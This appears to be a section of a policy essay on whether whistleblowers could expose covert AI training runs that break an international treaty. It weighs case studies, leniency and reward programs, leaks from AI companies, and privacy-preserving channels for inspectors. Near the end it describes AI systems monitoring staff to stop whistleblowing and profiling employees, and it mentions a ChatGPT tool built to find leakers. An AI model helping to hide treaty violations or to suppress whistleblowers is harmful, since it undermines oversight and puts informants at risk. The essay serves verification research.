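Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They usually took 1.5 to 3 hours per case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the motive.

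At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had an apparently moral reason for speaking, and the motives of the other four are unclear. Many had other reasons too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of money. Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming good motives, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had stayed silent. They cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though the law entitled them to 15% to 25% of any money recovered.

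The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, a form of the selection bias that affects Grimes's three programs. The 87% is therefore the share of successful whistleblowers who had moral motives. The share of morally troubled insiders who speak could be one in two or one in a thousand, and the 30 cases would look the same, so we can't use them to estimate p.

The lists also favor famous cases, which probably distorts the figure for anonymity. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought to remain anonymous, and Beri and Baker suspect the true share is higher, because stories with a named hero are more likely to become well known. Three of the four, Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, disclosed US government secrets, and Manning and Winner lost their anonymity.

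At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which may be too slow for a six-month run. Half of them went first to somebody inside the organisation, although at least 83% eventually reported outside it. In a covert project, an internal complaint would go to the people who run it, and they could remove the complainer before she told anyone else. This supports a model in which the hazard of a leak starts low, and some of those who would eventually have gone outside never get the chance.

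### Recruits and penalties

At most a third of the 30 whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. That fits Dentith's objection that the three men in Grimes's cases were not conspirators. A covert project would have fewer bystanders at its center, because everyone working on the model would know it was forbidden and would have agreed to help, willingly or under pressure.

An agreement restricting AI research would also change who is willing to join a covert project. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the few who still joined would be unusually committed and unlikely to talk.

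The same reluctance makes recruitment dangerous. Suppose a project needs 300 researchers and one in five of the people it approaches says yes. It has to approach 1,500 people, and the 1,200 who refuse will know that somebody is hiring for something secret. Scher suggests that inspectors could add to the danger with sting operations, posing as recruiters to find people willing to break the rules. A government could avoid the problem by ordering people to take part, but conscripts have less reason to be loyal than volunteers.

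Vetting is also harder outside the research team. Baker and colleagues list people who would know something about a hidden data center, including maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and workers in finance, procurement and legal departments. The contributor lists of well-known models leave most of these people out. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI, 529 to Llama 3 at Meta and 1,254 to Gemini at Google. A forecast that takes its headcount from such a list includes the most carefully vetted people but omits many who were hardly vetted.

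The penalties for talking would be far heavier than anything Buxtun or Whitehurst faced. Snowden left the United States before his first disclosures appeared, and he faces charges under the Espionage Act. The United States and China both allow the death penalty for the most serious kinds of espionage.

Heavier penalties surely lower p, but nobody knows by how much. Fear of retaliation discouraged people from speaking in at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases. The fear was reasonable, since employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, and four people received death threats. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) cites three studies in which people who expected retaliation were less inclined to report. Those studies measured intentions, and what people say they would do about an office scandal is weak evidence of what they would do at the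 risk of execution. Snowden, Manning and the Los Alamos spies all leaked knowing that they risked at least long prison terms.

Legal protection can offset an employer's threats, but it works badly when the employer is the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that it is an open question whether protections for AI whistleblowers should extend to contractors. Snowden was a contractor, and a covert project would probably rely on many of them. Even a strong statute would not protect them if the government that enforces it is also the one breaking the agreement.

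### A plain violation that is easy to check

Insiders who leak for moral reasons must first conclude that something is wrong, which many people at Tuskegee and the FBI may never have done. Staff on a covert training run would have less room for doubt. The preamble of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. If governments signed such an agreement, an engineer ordered to violate it would know that her own leaders had endorsed the reason for reporting the project.

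The government could answer that the other side is already cheating and that the project is self-defense. Many insiders would believe it, and some would then stay silent for moral reasons too, as workers on the Manhattan Project did out of loyalty to soldiers at the front. So moral reasons would favor exposure only for insiders who reject the official justification, and the 87% isn't evidence otherwise.

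A violation would be easier to prove than most scandals if the agreement had simple rules. The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and treats unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developers say. An electrician who has seen several racks of AI chips in an undeclared building could therefore report a violation without knowing what the chips compute, and inspectors could check the claim in one visit.

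Without such a rule, an insider has to convince outsiders that an AI system is dangerously capable, which is much harder. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company that secretly uses AI to rapidly accelerate its research. If a researcher announced this on social media, people might think she was overselling AI. Commenters thought she would need the model's outputs, its logs or a large volume of internal correspondence to be believed. One pointed out that the company could also spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one. In the leak model, false leaks make a true leak less likely to expose the project, but they don't stop anybody from talking.

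An inspectorate might also fail to act on a good report. Scher recommends short-notice inspections modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a member state can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever done so. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases had doubted that anyone would act on their reports, and insiders would have the same doubt about an inspectorate that had never used its power to inspect.

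### What rewards and leniency can change

Governments can change p, which Grimes treats as a fixed property of people. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from cartels. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation had started. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller fitted a model to twenty years of the department's cartel cases and estimated that the new policy raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

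Miller could see only the cartels that the department caught, so he had to infer both effects from the timing of discoveries. If a policy makes detection more likely, discoveries jump at first, as the authorities catch existing cartels. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to catch. Discoveries followed that pattern after 1993. If a government introduced rewards for reporting covert AI runs, a later decline in reports would likewise not prove that the rewards had failed.

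Over six months, a 62% increase in p would raise the chance of exposure for a project with 1,000 insiders from 11.5% to 18% at Grimes's highest rate, and from 0.2% to 0.3% at his lowest. The policy would therefore make much difference only if insiders already leak fairly often.

The cartel result probably would not carry over to a state project. Leniency works because each firm fears that another will confess first, and because the authority it confesses to can grant immunity. An engineer in a covert project has no such authority at home. Foreign suppliers are more like cartel members. A chip broker in a third country could confess to its own government, and would have reason to hurry if other brokers might confess first.

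Financial regulators pay individuals instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. Only four of their 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so money's minor role in those cases doesn't show that rewards don't work.

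These results show that rewards help, but the SEC's figures can't be turned into a leak rate because nobody knows how many employees saw a fraud and said nothing. A popular program also creates a lot of work. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. Critics say the program's staff of 30 to 50 is far too small.

Nobody collects a fine when one superpower catches another cheating, so a treaty could not pay rewards as a percentage of the penalty and would need a different source of money. Beri and Baker draw on economic work by Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the violator's gain from cheating and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both would be enormous for a covert AI project. Large rewards also attract false reports, but Givati argues that these weaken compliance only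 if they succeed. A government that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply.

### Leaks from AI companies

Information has often leaked from AI companies in the past two years, and their staff resemble the researchers a covert project would need. *Anonymous Sources*, by AIWI, a group that helps insiders at AI companies, describes 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. The table shows six of them.

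| What came out | Company | Who spoke | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing cut from months to days | OpenAI | Eight people familiar with the testing | Financial Times |
| Problems with Behemoth, an unreleased Llama 4 model | Meta | Unnamed engineers | The Wall Street Journal |
| Rules that let chatbots talk to children "sensually" | Meta | One employee | Reuters |
| User requests for child sexual abuse material | xAI | More than 30 current and former workers | Business Insider |
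| Reluctance to publish research on job losses | OpenAI | Four people | WIRED |
| A custom version of ChatGPT for finding leakers | OpenAI | One person | The Information |

Most cases reached the public mainly through the press. The consequences were sometimes large, as when Meta rewrote its rules and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after the Reuters story. AIWI counted more anonymous cases in this one year than named cases in nearly a decade, which supports Beri and Baker's suspicion that their 13% is too low.

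AIWI gives no staff numbers, so any leak rate depends on an assumed headcount. If OpenAI had between 2,000 and 6,000 employees on average, seven disclosures in a year would be a rate of 1.2 to 3.5 per thousand employee-years. That is roughly 300 to 850 times Grimes's lowest rate, and 3.5 is close to the Manhattan Project's rate of 3.9 per thousand person-years for loose talk.

The comparison with Grimes is misleading, however, because his rate is for one secret and an AI company has many. If OpenAI had 100 secrets that a journalist would have printed, the rate per secret would be 1.2 to 3.5 per 100,000 employee-years, which is between his lowest and highest rates. The 100 is a guess, and doubling it would halve the rate per secret.

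The count of seven is uncertain too. One of the OpenAI cases concerns subpoenas the company sent to its critics, and much of the information came from the critics themselves. AIWI also selected its cases and left out ordinary product leaks, so the full number of leaks is certainly higher. Like Grimes, AIWI could list only the secrets that came out.

Even a good estimate for companies might not apply to a guarded state project. The people who spoke to reporters mostly risked their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit, and some had already left. They worked in countries where newspapers can print their stories. A covert project could forbid its staff to leave and keep journalists away from them. It could also monitor them more closely than companies do, although companies are catching up. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team gave its custom ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents,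 then fed it news articles to identify who had known the leaked facts. A state could run such a system continuously, without waiting for a leak to be published.

The Behemoth story is the closest to a covert run, because it was about the state of a large model that the company had not released. It suggests that people who work on such models will talk about them when the risk is moderate. Company leaks cannot show whether they would still talk if it put their lives at risk.

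### What verification researchers expect

Researchers who design ways to check AI agreements disagree about how much to rely on insiders. Scher sorts eight methods for finding covert projects by priority and puts whistleblowers first. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods. This is an informal judgment about costs and benefits, and he doesn't estimate how many projects either would find.

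Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. They expect these programs to strengthen the technical layers too, since anyone who tampers with a monitoring device needs accomplices who might talk. But they doubt that whistleblower incentives would overcome a major government effort to compartmentalize a project and select loyal staff.

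The two assessments are compatible, because Scher is comparing methods of finding a hidden project with one another, and all of them are weak. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus mostly on hardware. They argue that states can't reliably learn from outside what computations a rival is running, so they propose checks that the rival helps to install in its data centers. Those checks cover only the data centers that inspectors know about, and they take time to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that some of the most informative methods will take two years or more to develop, while Scher considers whistleblower programs straightforward to set up. Insiders might therefore be one of the few sources available in the first years of an agreement.

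### Channels that protect the source

To make reporting safer, Scher recommends anonymous channels and guarantees of asylum that extend to the whistleblower's family. He also wants leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. As precedent, he cites CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. A government that intends to comply gives up little by making such a declaration, and its staff will remember the instruction if it later cheats.

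Baker and colleagues point out that anonymous internet services are a poor channel for somebody under video surveillance or with a compromised computer. They suggest that foreign inspectors physically secure a building near the AI company's offices. The company would regularly send relevant employees there for visits of equal length, so that the length of a visit wouldn't show who had talked. Inspectors could also show an employee what her employer had declared about her work and ask whether it was true. She might then reveal a violation she hadn't known about.

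This would work well for a declared laboratory that cheats, but a covert project could leave its staff off the list of visitors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publication records and social media, which could reveal that a well-known researcher was missing but would not reveal a technician who had never published anything.

A confidential channel can also fail after the report arrives. If an inspector turns up a week after an engineer made her report, and only five people knew about the site, the project's security staff have five suspects. Richter and Kusner propose a way to limit this risk. An auditor receives reports and repeatedly chooses which of several sites to inspect, with enough randomness that adding or removing any single report changes the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most δ. They prove that seeing every inspection then raises a violator's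 probability of guessing correctly whether a given report exists by at most δ/2. With δ at 0.1, a guess that would have been right half the time is right at most 55% of the time.

The simplest way to provide this is for the auditor to ignore the reports at a certain rate and choose a site at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this performs badly. With C sites, the auditor must choose at random with probability at least

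1 − δC/(C − 1).

For 20 sites and δ = 0.1, that is 89%, and the auditor inspects the most-reported site at most 15% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The paper's own method keeps a running count of reports for each site, adds random noise to the counts and inspects the site with the highest noisy count. It finds the right site more often as that site's lead in reports grows.

But a covert run may produce only one report, and the guarantee then protects the violator as well. If a site has a 5% chance of inspection without the report, the report can raise it to at most 15%. No method that keeps the guarantee can avoid this, because the guarantee is defined by that limit. An inspectorate that wants to act on a single credible letter has to expose the letter's author to suspicion. It could use the letter to direct a satellite and then cite the image as the reason for its visit. This would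 give the violator another explanation for the visit, but it would give the source no formal guarantee. Asylum avoids the problem by getting the whistleblower out before the inspection, but her disappearance would warn the project to start hiding evidence.

### An AI workforce and a few people

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that human sources could become much less useful because a company could give most of the work to AI systems directed by a very small team of scientists. The company could move the replaced staff to other projects, since a wave of departures would attract attention. AI systems could monitor every internal computer for attempts at whistleblowing and profile employees to keep the likeliest whistleblowers off sensitive work. The AI workers can't leave the building, and their operators can erase their memories.

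The post's author thinks the critical period might last a few months and come after most of the data centers have been built, so outsiders would see little new construction. The author calls a secret acceleration "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and concedes that foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover it. In the comments, the author became somewhat more optimistic that a whistleblower could make a credible claim, and advised potential whistleblowers to decide beforehand what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

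Some of the argument depends on the secret being legal. A company that keeps its progress quiet can put its machines in known data centers and tell investors something close to the truth. A project that violates an agreement has to hide the machines too, so the people who could leak also include builders, guards and suppliers, whom AI doesn't replace.

Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert project would then need someone to remove that training before using the systems, which would add another person who could leak.
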